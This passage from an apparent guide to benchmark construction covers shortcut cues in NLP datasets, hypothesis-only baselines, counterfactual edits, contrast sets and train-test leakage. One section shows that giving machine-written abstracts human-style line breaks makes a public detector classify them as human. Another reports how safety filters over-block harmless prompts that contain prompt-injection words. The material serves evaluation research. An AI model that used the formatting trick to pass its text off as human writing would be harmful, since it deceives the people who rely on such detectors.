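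On SPR, the hypothesis-only model beat the best published score for models that saw both sentences, which was 80.6%. Crowd workers' habits can't explain this result, because SPR's hypotheses come from templates, which produce sentences such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing". The people a sentence describes are usually aware of what they are doing, so a model may be able to answer many of the questions from ordinary knowledge, without the premise. The hypothesis-only model's chance-level result on DPR is weak evidence that the dataset is balanced, because the task may have been too hard for any model of the time. The best published model that saw both sentences scored 49.5%.

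### When language models write the examples

Replacing crowd workers with a language model does not remove the problem. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions given to SNLI's crowd workers and had each write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers based on BERT, which reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the machine-written hypotheses, compared with 72% on the human-written ones.

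The models used fewer patterns than people did and repeated them more often. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them. Some words that gave away the label, such as "couch" in Mistral's contradictions, came directly from the prompt. A classifier trained only on people's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on other people's, which suggests that GPT-4 wrote with the same habits as people but less variety.

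These models are now old, but newer ones still produce cues under some instructions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, had GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick write new pairs from two kinds of prompt. One kind used MultiNLI's instructions and examples, and the other ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The researchers then removed every noun from the pairs and tested eight language models on them. All eight lost less performance on the pairs written in MultiNLI's style than on the others. Telling the writer model which cues to avoid therefore seems to help, but the builder should still run the hypothesis-only baseline on the new pairs.

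### Probing the test set itself

Many recent benchmarks have only a test set, which leaves nothing to train a baseline on. Even when there is a training portion, a baseline trained on it can miss regularities peculiar to the test set. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang et al., 2025) proposes the Test-set Stress-Test to get around both problems. As in confident learning, the builder trains a model repeatedly, leaving out a different part of the test set each time, so that every question is answered by a model that never trained on it. The model is a language model that sees the questions but not the images they are about. The builder then subtracts the score the same model gets without this training, and the difference shows how much it learned from the test set's own regularities.

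Training a model without showing it any video raised its score from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms in videos. More than half of the answers to the benchmark's counting questions were "2". On CV-Bench, which asks about images, the gain was 13.1 points. Among its questions about which of two objects is closer, 64 offered books as an option, and books were the answer to 60 of them.

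The result was different on MMMU, a set of exam-style questions with images. Training did not raise the score, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without seeing the images. This suggests that GPT-4o relied on prior knowledge, which a benchmark builder can't remove by rebalancing the answers. Text benchmarks have this problem too. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that models can answer many questions in BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, from prior knowledge, even though its questions lack the cues that MultiNLI has.

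Brown and colleagues demonstrated the method only on visual benchmarks, but it does not require images. The builder of a sentence-pair benchmark would hide the premises, and the builder of a reading test would hide the passages. Questions that share a source should go into the same part of the data, because otherwise recognising the source can raise the probe's score. When Brown and colleagues grouped VSI-Bench questions by scene, the language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, but the score of a simpler probe based on hand-made features fell from 43.0 to 38.8.

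The probe also scores each question on how answerable it is without the image, so a builder can find and rewrite the worst ones. Brown and colleagues instead used hand-written filters to remove 54% of VSI-Bench. For one model trained on similar questions, the advantage from seeing the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. Filtering also changed the mix of question types substantially, so they released the filtered set as a separate benchmark.

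### Finding the words that carry the cue

A partial-input score shows that there are cues somewhere in what the model saw. To find individual words, count the texts that contain each word and the share of them that carry a given label, then compare that share with the one expected if the word had no connection to the label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use the standard test for a proportion:

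z = (observed share − expected share) ÷ √(p(1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the expected share and n is the number of texts with the word. In a balanced two-class dataset, p is 0.5. A word found in 400 texts, 260 of them positive, has an observed share of 0.65, so z = 0.15 ÷ 0.025 = 6.

A dataset contains thousands of different words, and some will be associated with a label by chance. To account for this in SNLI, Gardner and colleagues divided their 1% significance level by the 28,000 words in the vocabulary, which gives a z-score threshold of about 5. In a balanced two-class dataset, a word that occurs in 400 texts would reach that threshold if about 250 of the texts were positive. A word that occurs in 20 texts, all positive, has a z-score of only 4.5 and misses the threshold, although it would top a list ranked only by the share of positive texts.

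The z value measures the strength of the evidence that a cue exists, not how much the cue helps a model. A word in 40,000 texts, 51.5% of them positive, also has a z of 6, but it is almost useless for predicting any one label. In a dataset of 10,000 texts, labelling all 400 texts with the 65% word as positive gets 60 more of them right than guessing, which adds 0.6 points to accuracy. Many weak cues together can add much more, so the bag-of-words score belongs next to the word list. Like the Wilson interval, the test assumes independent texts. If 200 of the 400 came from one website, the word may only indicate that a text came from that website.

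Collecting more texts by the same method doesn't reduce the imbalance. If a builder starts with equal numbers of positive and negative texts containing a word and tends to pass over a fraction r of the negative ones, the positive share will be about 1 ÷ (2 − r), whatever the size of the dataset. Passing over 46% of them gives the 65% above. A larger dataset makes the imbalance easier to detect and easier for a model to learn.

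Models do learn such weak cues. Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI and gave it one-word inputs. The model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words with the highest z values for that label than for the words with the lowest. One-word inputs are unnatural, as they point out, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

### How much the rest of the text adds

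Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure cues in bits, using the probabilities that a model gives to the labels. The V stands for a family of models, such as all versions of BERT that training could produce. The builder trains one model on the texts and another on empty inputs, which can learn only the class shares. Then

usable information = H(label) − H(label given text),

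where H is the average, over held-out texts, of −log₂ of the probability given to the correct label. With two equal classes, the model trained on empty inputs gives each label a probability of 0.5, so H(label) is 1 bit. If the other model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 every time, 0.15 bits of uncertainty remain, and the text holds 0.85 bits of usable information.

To compare a cue with the whole text, the builder repeats the calculation with everything but the cue removed. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this for a widely used dataset of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The full tweets contained 0.724 bits of information that BERT could use. When they deleted every word except 50 potentially offensive ones, 0.490 bits remained. The rest of the text added about 0.23 bits, or about a third of the total.

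Subtraction works here because the full text contains the cue. For two separate inputs, the builder should train one model on the first input and another on both, then compare how uncertain the label remains under each. Ethayarajh and colleagues found this way that the 50 words added 0.482 bits of information about the label beyond the tweet's overall sentiment. Nearly all the information in those words was therefore separate from whether the tweet was positive or negative.

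On SNLI, BERT could use about 1.19 bits of information about the label from the sentence pairs and 0.57 from the hypotheses alone, a little under half as much. Measured by accuracy, a hypothesis-only BERT achieves about two thirds of the full model's gain over chance, probably because a model without the premise is often right but unsure. Usable information depends on the chosen models and is sensitive to overtraining. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests, models trained for too long became less certain of the correct label well before they began to choose wrong ones, so usable information fell while accuracy declined only slightly.

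### Fair and unfair cues

None of these measurements shows whether a cue is a shortcut. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position, that every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious in a language understanding task. They argue that a competent reader works out the meaning from how words combine, so no single word should by itself give any information about the label. For example, "amazing" may be common in positive film reviews, but it also appears in sarcasm and after "not".

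The argument is right for a benchmark that is supposed to show whether models understand how people express sentiment. Applied to every benchmark, it would rule out almost any honest sample of film reviews, since people who liked a film write "amazing" more often. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system for sorting real reviews should use the word. For most builders, it is more useful to ask why a word goes with a label. "Amazing" predicts praise because of what it means, so it will also predict praise in reviews collected by someone else. Liu and colleagues found that 85.2% of SNLI hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions. This is not because of what the phrase means, but because video games were a handy activity for workers who had to invent something that the people in a photo were not doing. The link should therefore be weaker in sentences written for other purposes.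 A builder can test this by checking whether a word or phrase goes with the same label as often in texts from another source.

Hate speech is a harder case. A slur is fair evidence of hate, and a moderator would want a classifier to notice it. But if 50 words supply two thirds of the usable information, the benchmark is a weak test of whether a model can recognise hate phrased in other words. The tweets also contain a similar cue that is unfair. Annotators labelled slurs as hate speech and often labelled the variants that members of the targeted group use among themselves as offensive. A model that learns this will flag ordinary speech in African-American English.

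For multiple-choice tests, *BenchMarker* (2026) offers a way to separate the two kinds of cue. A model that answers correctly from the options alone may have exploited a pattern, such as one option that looks unlike the others, or it may have worked out the missing question, which is close to answering it. *BenchMarker* therefore has language models guess the question, and flags an item only if the models choose the right option and their guess does not match the real question.

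### What the baselines leave open

A partial-input model can fail on a dataset full of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis in SNLI, so that the combination determined the label. With A in the premise, for example, B in the hypothesis meant entailment, D neutral and F contradiction. With C in the premise, the same three code words stood for different labels. Neither code word alone predicts the label, so a model that sees only one sentence learns nothing from its code word, while a model that sees both can score 100% from the code words alone.

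Real data can contain hidden cues in the same way. Feng and colleagues' hypothesis-only BERT scored 70.1% on SNLI. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so the model solved 15% of the pairs it had got wrong without the noun. In one pair, whose hypothesis was that a boy is crying, adding "camera" was enough for the model to choose contradiction, apparently because children in photo captions smile at cameras. SWAG, a test of choosing the most plausible ending, had wrong answers that had been screened against partial-input models, but BERT solved it easily with the full input. A weak baseline is therefore evidence against the particular shortcut it tests, but it shows little about other shortcuts or the benchmark as a whole.

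The opposite mistake is to assume that a full model must use a cue because a partial-input model can. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained RoBERTa on SNLI hypotheses alone and on complete pairs, with accuracies of 70% and 91%. They then took 300 test pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise, but not the hypothesis, so that the correct label changed. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would have given the same answer as before and been wrong.

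For five of the six kinds of label change, the full model was right on 76% to 90% of the rewritten pairs, so it was clearly using the premise. For pairs that changed from neutral to entailment, it was right on only 42%. Its average accuracy across all six kinds was about 73%, well below its 91% on ordinary pairs. The rewritten pairs may have been harder, but the cues could also have contributed to the drop.

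A full model may beat the baseline overall and still get some texts wrong that the baseline gets right, so comparing their overall scores isn't enough. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) therefore counts these gains and losses separately, and a benchmark builder can do the same by comparing the two models' answers text by text. If the full model beats the baseline by 21 points, it may have gained 21 and lost none, or gained 30 and lost 9. In the second case, the texts that make up the 9-point loss are the ones to read first.

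## Changing the text to see which cues a model uses

Partial-input baselines and ordinary test scores don't show which of a dataset's cues a given model uses. To find out, researchers have to edit the text so that the cue and the correct label no longer agree, then see which one the model follows, as Srikanth and Rudinger did with their rewritten premises. Hiding half the input from the trained model isn't enough. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model that has only seen complete sentence pairs may react to a missing sentence for reasons unrelated to the cue.

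An edit can preserve the right answer or change it. Suppose a builder suspects that a film review classifier relies on the word "amazing".

| Edit | Example | Right answer | Sign that the model relies on the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-preserving: remove the cue | "an amazing film" becomes "a wonderful film" | Still positive | The prediction changes |
| Answer-changing: keep the cue | "an amazing film" becomes "far from an amazing film" | Now negative | The prediction stays the same |

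A careful test includes both edits that preserve the correct answer and edits that change it, because a model can pass the first kind by giving every text the same label and the second by switching its label whenever anything changes.

### Edits that change the right answer

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a task in which a model sees a claim, a reason and two assumptions, and must pick the one that lets the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the score of people without training in the task.

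BERT scored as high as 71% when it saw only the assumptions, without the claim and the reason. In 64% of the items, the word "not" appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and that assumption was right 61% of the time.

The wrong assumption in each item supports the opposite claim, so Niven and Kao could reverse the right answer by negating the claim. They added a negated copy of every item to the test set. Each pair of assumptions then appeared twice with opposite answers, so a model looking only at the assumptions must score 50%. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on the new test, and its best run reached 53%. This is stronger evidence than the 71%, which compares best runs. It also doesn't depend on knowing which words carried the cue, which matters because the assumption with "not" was right only 52% of the time in the original test portion, so BERT must have picked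 up other cues as well. The result is for a 2019 model trained on 1,210 items, and a current model might do well on both versions.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that a model might answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. In MultiNLI's training set, 2,158 pairs supported that rule and only 261 contradicted it. They built a test called HANS, with 30,000 new pairs generated from 30 sentence templates rather than edited from MultiNLI. The rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. For example, "the doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer visited the doctors", though the words are the same.

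On HANS, four models trained on MultiNLI were almost always right where the rule worked. Where it failed, most of their scores were below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT, with about 84% accuracy on MultiNLI, got every pair with swapped subject and object wrong. People also find HANS harder than MultiNLI, and crowd workers averaged 76% on it, but they did equally well whether or not the rule worked. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, making it about 8% larger, most of the failures disappeared. The models could therefore learn the distinction, but few MultiNLI examples required it.

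A follow-up with HANS is evidence that a dataset's cues don't determine a model's behaviour. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, but between 0% and 66.2% on HANS pairs with swapped subject and object. Because every run used the same training data, word counts in MultiNLI could not have predicted these differences. A builder who tests edited inputs on one trained model therefore learns only about that run, and needs several runs to draw conclusions about the architecture.

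For tasks with paired inputs, Elazar and colleagues replace the premise with one from a randomly chosen pair, which takes almost no manual work. Two unrelated sentences are nearly always neutral, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. They measure how often it does.

The 12 models changed their answers on only 47% to 82% of the swapped MultiNLI pairs, so they often ignored the premise. On three reading-comprehension datasets, they changed their answers more than 95% of the time. Models that saw only part of the input beat the majority-class baseline on those datasets by 32 to 71 points, so the datasets contain strong cues that the models given the full input did not rely on.

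The swap also revealed differences that accuracy did not. T5-large, a pretrained language model, scored 89.3% on MultiNLI and changed its answer on 71.5% of the swapped pairs. After Elazar and colleagues added swapped pairs, labelled neutral, to its training data, it changed its answer on 99.7% and still scored 89.3%. Giving GPT-3 more worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy, but with three sets of examples it changed its answer on 62% of the swapped MultiNLI pairs, compared with 93% with none.

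However, passing this test proves little. Random sentences share few words, so a model that relied entirely on word overlap would detect the swap and still fail HANS.

### Contrast sets

Builders can test a model more closely by editing texts by hand. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes that builders take texts from their own test portion and make small changes that usually reverse the right answer. A contrast set is one original text together with its edited versions. For example, in a dataset of arguments about policy, changing the claim "schools should require uniforms" to "schools should ban uniforms" turns an argument against the claim into an argument for it.

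The main measure is consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every version right. The team made contrast sets for ten datasets and, for four of these, also tested researchers who had not written the edits. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Model, original texts | Model, edited texts | Model's consistency | People, original texts | People, edited texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
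| IMDB (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (arguments) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| QUOREF (who or what a text refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

People did nearly as well on the edited texts as on the originals, except on QUOREF, so in most cases the edits did not simply make the task harder. On the IMDB reviews, BERT scored almost as high as people on the original texts but ten points lower than people on the edited ones.

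The IMDB row also shows that in nearly every pair BERT failed, it gave both reviews the same label although the edit had reversed the review's meaning. Each set there is a pair, one positive review and one negative, so a model that gets exactly one wrong has given both the same label. BERT was wrong on about 6% of originals and 16% of edits, and failed 22% of pairs. Because the two error rates add up to the share of failed pairs, BERT almost never got both reviews in a pair wrong.

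Gardner and colleagues advise builders to write contrast sets before release and without looking at a model's answers, because seeing the answers would bias the edits towards that model's particular weaknesses. They also point out that contrast sets can only reveal failure. Nobody can write every small edit to a text, so a model with a high consistency score may still rely on cues that no edit changed.

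### Line breaks in machine-written science

*Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) uses answer-preserving edits to study detectors of machine-written text. It covers ten sets of scientific documents, each a mixture of human and machine writing. To check the data for surface cues, Voznyuk and Grabovoy first trained a logistic regression on 27 surface features, such as sentence length and comma rate. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.833 to 0.997 without any information about which words appeared.

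In three sets of preprint abstracts, most of the signal separating human from machine-written text was formatting. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of the original files, which fall about every 76 characters, while the language models' abstracts were mostly unbroken blocks. In one set, every human abstract contained a double space, but only 2% of the machine-written ones did. A program that checked only for a double space would have been about 99% accurate on that set.

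Whether a model can use this cue depends on how it reads text. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained two pretrained models on the same three sets, so the cue was equally present in the data for both. RoBERTa, which keeps spaces and line breaks when it splits text into pieces, scored 0.995 to 0.997, while DeBERTa, which discards them before processing the text, scored 0.687 to 0.773.

They then tested three public detectors that had not trained on these benchmarks. The edit must change the format without changing any words. A program can check that the words are unchanged by removing everything except letters and digits from both versions and comparing the results.

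1. Measure the formatting habits of each class in the dataset: line lengths, double spaces, curly quotation marks and dashes.
2. Take a machine-written text and reformat it with the human habits.
3. Separately, reformat the same text with the machine habits. This is the placebo edit.
4. Record how far each edit lowers the detector's score, which runs from 0 (human) to 1 (machine).

The result is

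net shift = average fall after the human-style edit − average fall after the placebo edit.

If the detector reacts similarly to any reformatting, both edits lower the score by similar amounts and the net shift is near zero. A positive shift means that human-style formatting in particular makes machine text look human to the detector. Voznyuk and Grabovoy also count how many of the detector's correct decisions each edit reverses, and again subtract the placebo's count. The table shows the results for the detector released with HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers.

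| Dataset | Machine texts the detector caught before editing | Correct decisions reversed, net of placebo | Net shift in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024 preprint abstracts | 32% | 45% | 0.200 |
| M4 preprint abstracts | 37% | 58% | 0.267 |
| COLING-2025 preprint abstracts | 44% | 42% | 0.207 |
| CHEAT (abstracts with no formatting cue) | 63% | −2% | −0.010 |
| IDMGSP (introductions, cue reversed) | 48% | −34% | −0.171 |

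On the preprint abstracts, changing line breaks and punctuation style reversed 42% to 58% of the detector's correct decisions beyond what the placebo did. (The paper's abstract gives 20–27%, which is evidently the shift in score.) The detector had initially caught fewer than half of the machine texts, so the reversals amount to 14% to 21% of all machine texts. The net shift is safer for comparing detectors because it covers every machine text, including those the detector had already missed.

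The last row of the table is a good control. In IDMGSP, about a quarter of the machine-written introductions contain line breaks and none of the human ones do, so the placebo edit is the one that adds them. If the detector treats line breaks as a sign of a human writer, the placebo should reverse more correct decisions there than the human-style edit, making the net shift negative. The shift was negative, with the placebo reversing 41.8% of the correct decisions and the human-style edit reversing 7.9%. A flaw in the measure that always pushed results upward could not have produced this.

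The other two detectors depended less on formatting. OpenAI's older detector for GPT-2 text had an average net shift of 0.132 on the preprint abstracts. RADAR, whose developers trained it against a program that paraphrases text to evade detection, averaged −0.004.

The 27-feature check predicted well where the HC3 detector would fail. Across the ten sets, the rank correlation between the check's macro-F1 and the share of reversed decisions was 0.94. Ten sets is a small sample, and six come from one family of datasets that reuse human texts, but the check takes almost no compute and a builder can run it before release.

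Voznyuk and Grabovoy also removed the formatting differences before training. RoBERTa's average macro-F1 fell from 0.981 to 0.907 on test texts from the dataset it was trained on and rose from 0.662 to 0.692 on the other nine datasets. This narrowed the gap by a third, mostly because the first score fell. The benefit was much larger where the cue had been strongest. Models trained on the raw preprint abstracts scored 0.333 on four collections without the formatting cue, the same as giving every text one label on balanced data. Models trained on the abstracts with uniform formatting averaged 0.652 on those collections, which is still poor, but they had learned something about the writing.

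### Harmless prompts with suspicious words

Safety filters are meant to block harmful requests to a chatbot based on what the requests ask for, so a natural test is to give them harmless requests that contain alarming words. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran several filters on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injection (text that tries to override a chatbot's instructions).

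IBM's filter Granite blocked 2 of the 113 prompts with one such word (1.77%), 6 of the 113 with two (5.31%) and 12 of the 113 with three (10.62%). These counts are small, and the Wilson ranges for the lowest and highest rates are 0.5% to 6.2% and 6.2% to 17.6%, so the rise is probably real but its size is uncertain. The groups also contain different prompts, not edited versions of the same ones, so they may differ in more than the number of suspicious words. The block rates of two other filters, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, rose less, to 3.54% and 2.65%. The researchers' own filter, LLaDA-Guard, blocked none.

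A second test in the same paper is closer to a true edit. The researchers paired each of 250 safe chatbot replies with a harmless request and with a harmful one. They asked the filters to judge only the reply, so the judgments should not have changed. With the harmful request, the share of replies judged unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It barely changed for two filters that use separate instructions for judging requests and replies.

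A filter that blocks nothing gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmless prompts. The largest version of Google's ShieldGemma let through 98% of another set of harmless prompts like "how to kill a mosquito". But its average F1 was only 36% on six benchmarks that also contain harmful material, apparently because it blocks so little at the usual cut-off. The matching test, in which the correct answer changes, would keep the alarming word and make the request harmful.

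### What can go wrong with an edit

An edit can make a text read oddly, and a model's accuracy may drop because of the oddness rather than the missing cue. The placebo edit controls for this by making the text equally odd while leaving the cue in place. When no placebo is available, the builder can ask people to label both the original and edited texts and compare their accuracy, as Gardner and colleagues did. On QUOREF, people's scores fell by 7 points and the model's by 15, so perhaps half of the model's drop has a cause other than the missing cue.

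The edit may also fail to change the right answer as intended. Elazar and colleagues read 50 swapped pairs from each dataset to check that the new label held. It did in 92% to 100% of cases for the ten datasets they kept, but in only 70% for SNLI, which they dropped. On SNLI, a model that always answered correctly would have seemed to ignore the premise in many cases. Most SNLI premises describe a man, a woman or a few people doing something. Under SNLI's conventions, two such sentences are about the same person where that is reasonable. A sentence about a man pointing at a chalkboard therefore contradicts one about a person hiking over rough ground, although the two sentences come from unrelated photos.

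Removing words is an especially risky way to test which cues a model uses, because it can change the correct label. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, built a filter that marks the words behind its verdict. To check that those words drove the verdicts, they masked the ones the filter was most confident about. On one test set, F1 on unsafe prompts fell from 86.5% to 66.7% with one word masked and to 40.4% with three. They conclude that the filter relies on the words it marks, which seems right, but the drop doesn't show that this reliance is a fault. Without "kill", the question "How to kill someone?" may no longer be harmful, in which case a perfect filter would also change its verdict and be marked wrong against the old label.

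To check that edited texts have the intended labels, a second person can label them without seeing the old or intended answers. Srikanth and Rudinger did this for their rewritten premises, and the second labels agreed with the intended ones at a kappa of 0.78. They also checked that the rewriting had not added new cues. A bag-of-words model that saw both sentences got only 16% of the rewritten SNLI pairs right, so simple word patterns did not help it label them.

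Editing texts by hand took Gardner and colleagues one to three minutes per edit for most datasets, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 edits. Edits to sentences with full grammatical annotation took 15 minutes each, which would come to 250 hours for 1,000. A builder who only wants to detect a serious failure needs far fewer edits. If a model scores 94% on the original texts but gets only 50 of 100 edited texts right, the Wilson range for the edited texts is 40% to 60%, which is clearly lower. At one to three minutes each, 100 edits take an afternoon.

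Some cues cannot be edited without changing the text in other ways. In the three collections of scientific abstracts without a formatting cue, average word length helped to separate human from machine writing. Lengthening the words in an abstract means replacing them, which also changes the style, the vocabulary and possibly the meaning. The builder can instead score the model on existing texts in which the cue suggests the wrong label, such as machine-written abstracts whose word length is typical of human ones. Such texts may be unusual in other respects too, so a low score on them is only weak evidence that the model relies on word length.

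## Separating test texts from training texts

A model can also score well on an unedited test set because the training set contained the same texts, or others from the same sources. Builders usually shuffle their texts and put about 80% in the training set, which spreads each publisher's articles across both sets. If a publisher supplied three articles and one lands in the test set, the chance that at least one of the others is in the training set is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. With ten articles it is practically certain. A random split therefore measures how well a model labels new texts from familiar sources. That suits a newspaper sorting its own readers' comments, but it overstates the accuracy of a tool that has to work on unfamiliar websites.

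Leakage is information that reaches a model in training or testing but would not be available in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers documenting errors in 17 scientific fields. All 22 reported leakage, and together they implicated 294 studies. The true number is probably higher, since most of the reviewers read only the studies' text, not their code. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage, from having no test set to leaving out borderline cases. They count the last as leakage because the test set no longer represents the population the claim is about. Dropping disputed texts from a test portion has the same effect.

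### Copies and near copies

A builder can find exact duplicates by putting every text in lower case, removing punctuation and extra spaces, and looking for identical strings in the training and test sets. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found that 19.37% of the test texts in a random split of the ISOT fake news dataset also occurred word for word in training. Keeping only one copy of each text before splitting prevents this overlap. Oversampling a small class has to wait until after the split, because it creates new copies.

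If a share d of the test texts have copies in training,

score = d × (accuracy on texts with copies) + (1 − d) × (accuracy on the rest).

Suppose 20% of the test texts are copied from the training set and the model gets all of them right. If it is 75% accurate on the rest, it scores 80%, so the copies add 5 points. If it is 98% accurate on the rest, the copies add only 0.4 points.

Near duplicates are harder to find because a reprinted story may have a new headline or one changed word. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of items two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. The items may be single words or overlapping runs of words. *TuneAhead* (2026) uses sets of tokens (words or pieces of words) and a similarity threshold such as 0.9.

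The unit used to compare texts matters when the texts are short. Two 300-word stories that differ in one word share 291 of the 301 five-word runs found in either story, a similarity of 0.97. Two 20-word tweets that differ in one word share only 11 of 21, or 0.52. Comparing single words instead gives the tweets a similarity of 0.90.

Comparing every pair is slow, so large projects use MinHash. A hash function turns each item into an arbitrary number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each text. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, s. The program repeats this with many hash functions and compares the results in groups. *FineWeb2* (2025), a pipeline for cleaning web text, uses runs of five and 14 groups of eight numbers. If a pair counts as a candidate when all eight numbers match in at least one group, the chance of catching it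 is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

With these settings, the chance of detecting a pair is over 99.9% at a similarity of 0.9, 92% at 0.8 and 5% at 0.5. They suit articles but would miss more than nine in ten pairs like the two tweets.

A small procedure for a labelled dataset is:

1. Clean the texts as for exact duplicates, and also remove standard headers and footers.
2. Choose the items: runs of five words for articles, single words or short strings of characters for posts.
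3. Use MinHash to propose candidate pairs, or compare every pair if there are only a few thousand texts, and calculate the exact similarity of each candidate.
4. Read about 100 pairs spread over the range of similarities, and set the threshold where they stop being versions of the same text.
5. Join linked pairs into groups, so that if A matches B and B matches C, all three belong together. Keep one text from each group, or put the whole group in one portion.

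Word overlap also produces false alarms. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, matched each test text with its most similar training text by counting words, leaving out very common ones. This method scored "good movie" and "it's still not a good movie" as identical, although they have opposite meanings.

Removing duplicates shrinks the training portion, which can itself lower accuracy. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) avoids this by keeping the trained model fixed and comparing its accuracy on test items with and without a near duplicate in training. The approach works equally well for text. In that study, accuracy fell by 5.3 to 10.5 points after de-duplication on four image datasets with substantial leakage, and did not measurably fall on two with little or none.

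### Shared sources and templates

Two texts can have different words and still come from the same author, publisher or document. To check for this, a builder can count the test texts whose source also appears in training, then shuffle the labels among sources, as Zhou and colleagues did, to see how well a model recognises the sources. A source-disjoint split prevents this overlap because no publisher, author or collection supplies both training and test texts. It needs several sources for each class, so it is impossible for a dataset like ISOT, whose real stories all come from one news agency.

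Elangovan and colleagues measured how overlap between training and test texts affects scores on AIMed, a dataset of sentences about interactions between proteins. A sentence that names several proteins appears several times, each time with a different pair marked, so a random split puts almost the same sentence in both the training and test sets. When they kept all sentences from the same document in the same set, the F1 score of the BioBERT model fell from 77.9 to 64.4. Two other models also lost more than ten points.

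Overlap doesn't always matter this much. On a set of film reviews, BERT was 93.4% accurate on test sentences with a similarity of 0.25 to 0.5 to their nearest training sentence, and 92.7% accurate on those with a similarity of 0.5 to 0.75. Those two bands held 95% of the test sentences. In a dataset for finding gene names, 2,308 of the 6,331 names in the test portion also appeared in training. That overlap makes leakage possible, but scores for each similarity band are needed to show whether it helped the model.

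Training and test texts can also share a template, which is less obvious than other shared sources. Two order confirmations from one shop, for example, may differ only in the name, date and price. Replacing names and numbers with placeholders before the duplicate search makes such pairs match, so the builder can put all texts from one template in the same portion. If the finished system will keep receiving the same templates, the builder can reasonably leave them in both portions, but should report the score on new templates separately.

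### Preprocessing on all the data

Information about the test texts can also reach a model before training, when its builder uses the whole dataset to choose features. Suppose a builder labels 200 texts by coin toss, then searches 10,000 words for ones that predict the labels. About 20 words will predict at least 61% of the labels correctly by chance. If the builder picks those 20 using all the texts, each will also predict about 61% of the test labels, although there is nothing to learn. Choosing words from the training texts alone brings the expected accuracy on the test labels back to 50%.

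The remedy is to fit every step, including the vocabulary, word weights and feature choice, on the training portion only, and then apply it unchanged to the test portion. Running the whole process on shuffled labels will expose leaks that involve the labels, since the score should fall to chance if there are none. Verma's score fell to an AUC of 0.497. Shuffling text by text won't reveal duplicates, because the copies can then get different labels.

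### Test texts in a language model's pretraining

A language model may have been trained on the test texts before the builder starts. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the main ways this happens: the training data includes benchmark files collected from the web, it includes blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, later training data resembles the benchmark, or developers include test items on purpose.

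A developer with access to the training data can search it for text that also appears in the test. *HRM-Text* (2026) looks for runs of 13 or 20 tokens that a test question shares with the training data, then compares scores on questions with little overlap to scores on questions with a lot. For one of its models on one reading benchmark, the difference was significant with runs of 13 but not with runs of 20. Such a search misses paraphrases, so *IronLLM* (2026) also searches by meaning.

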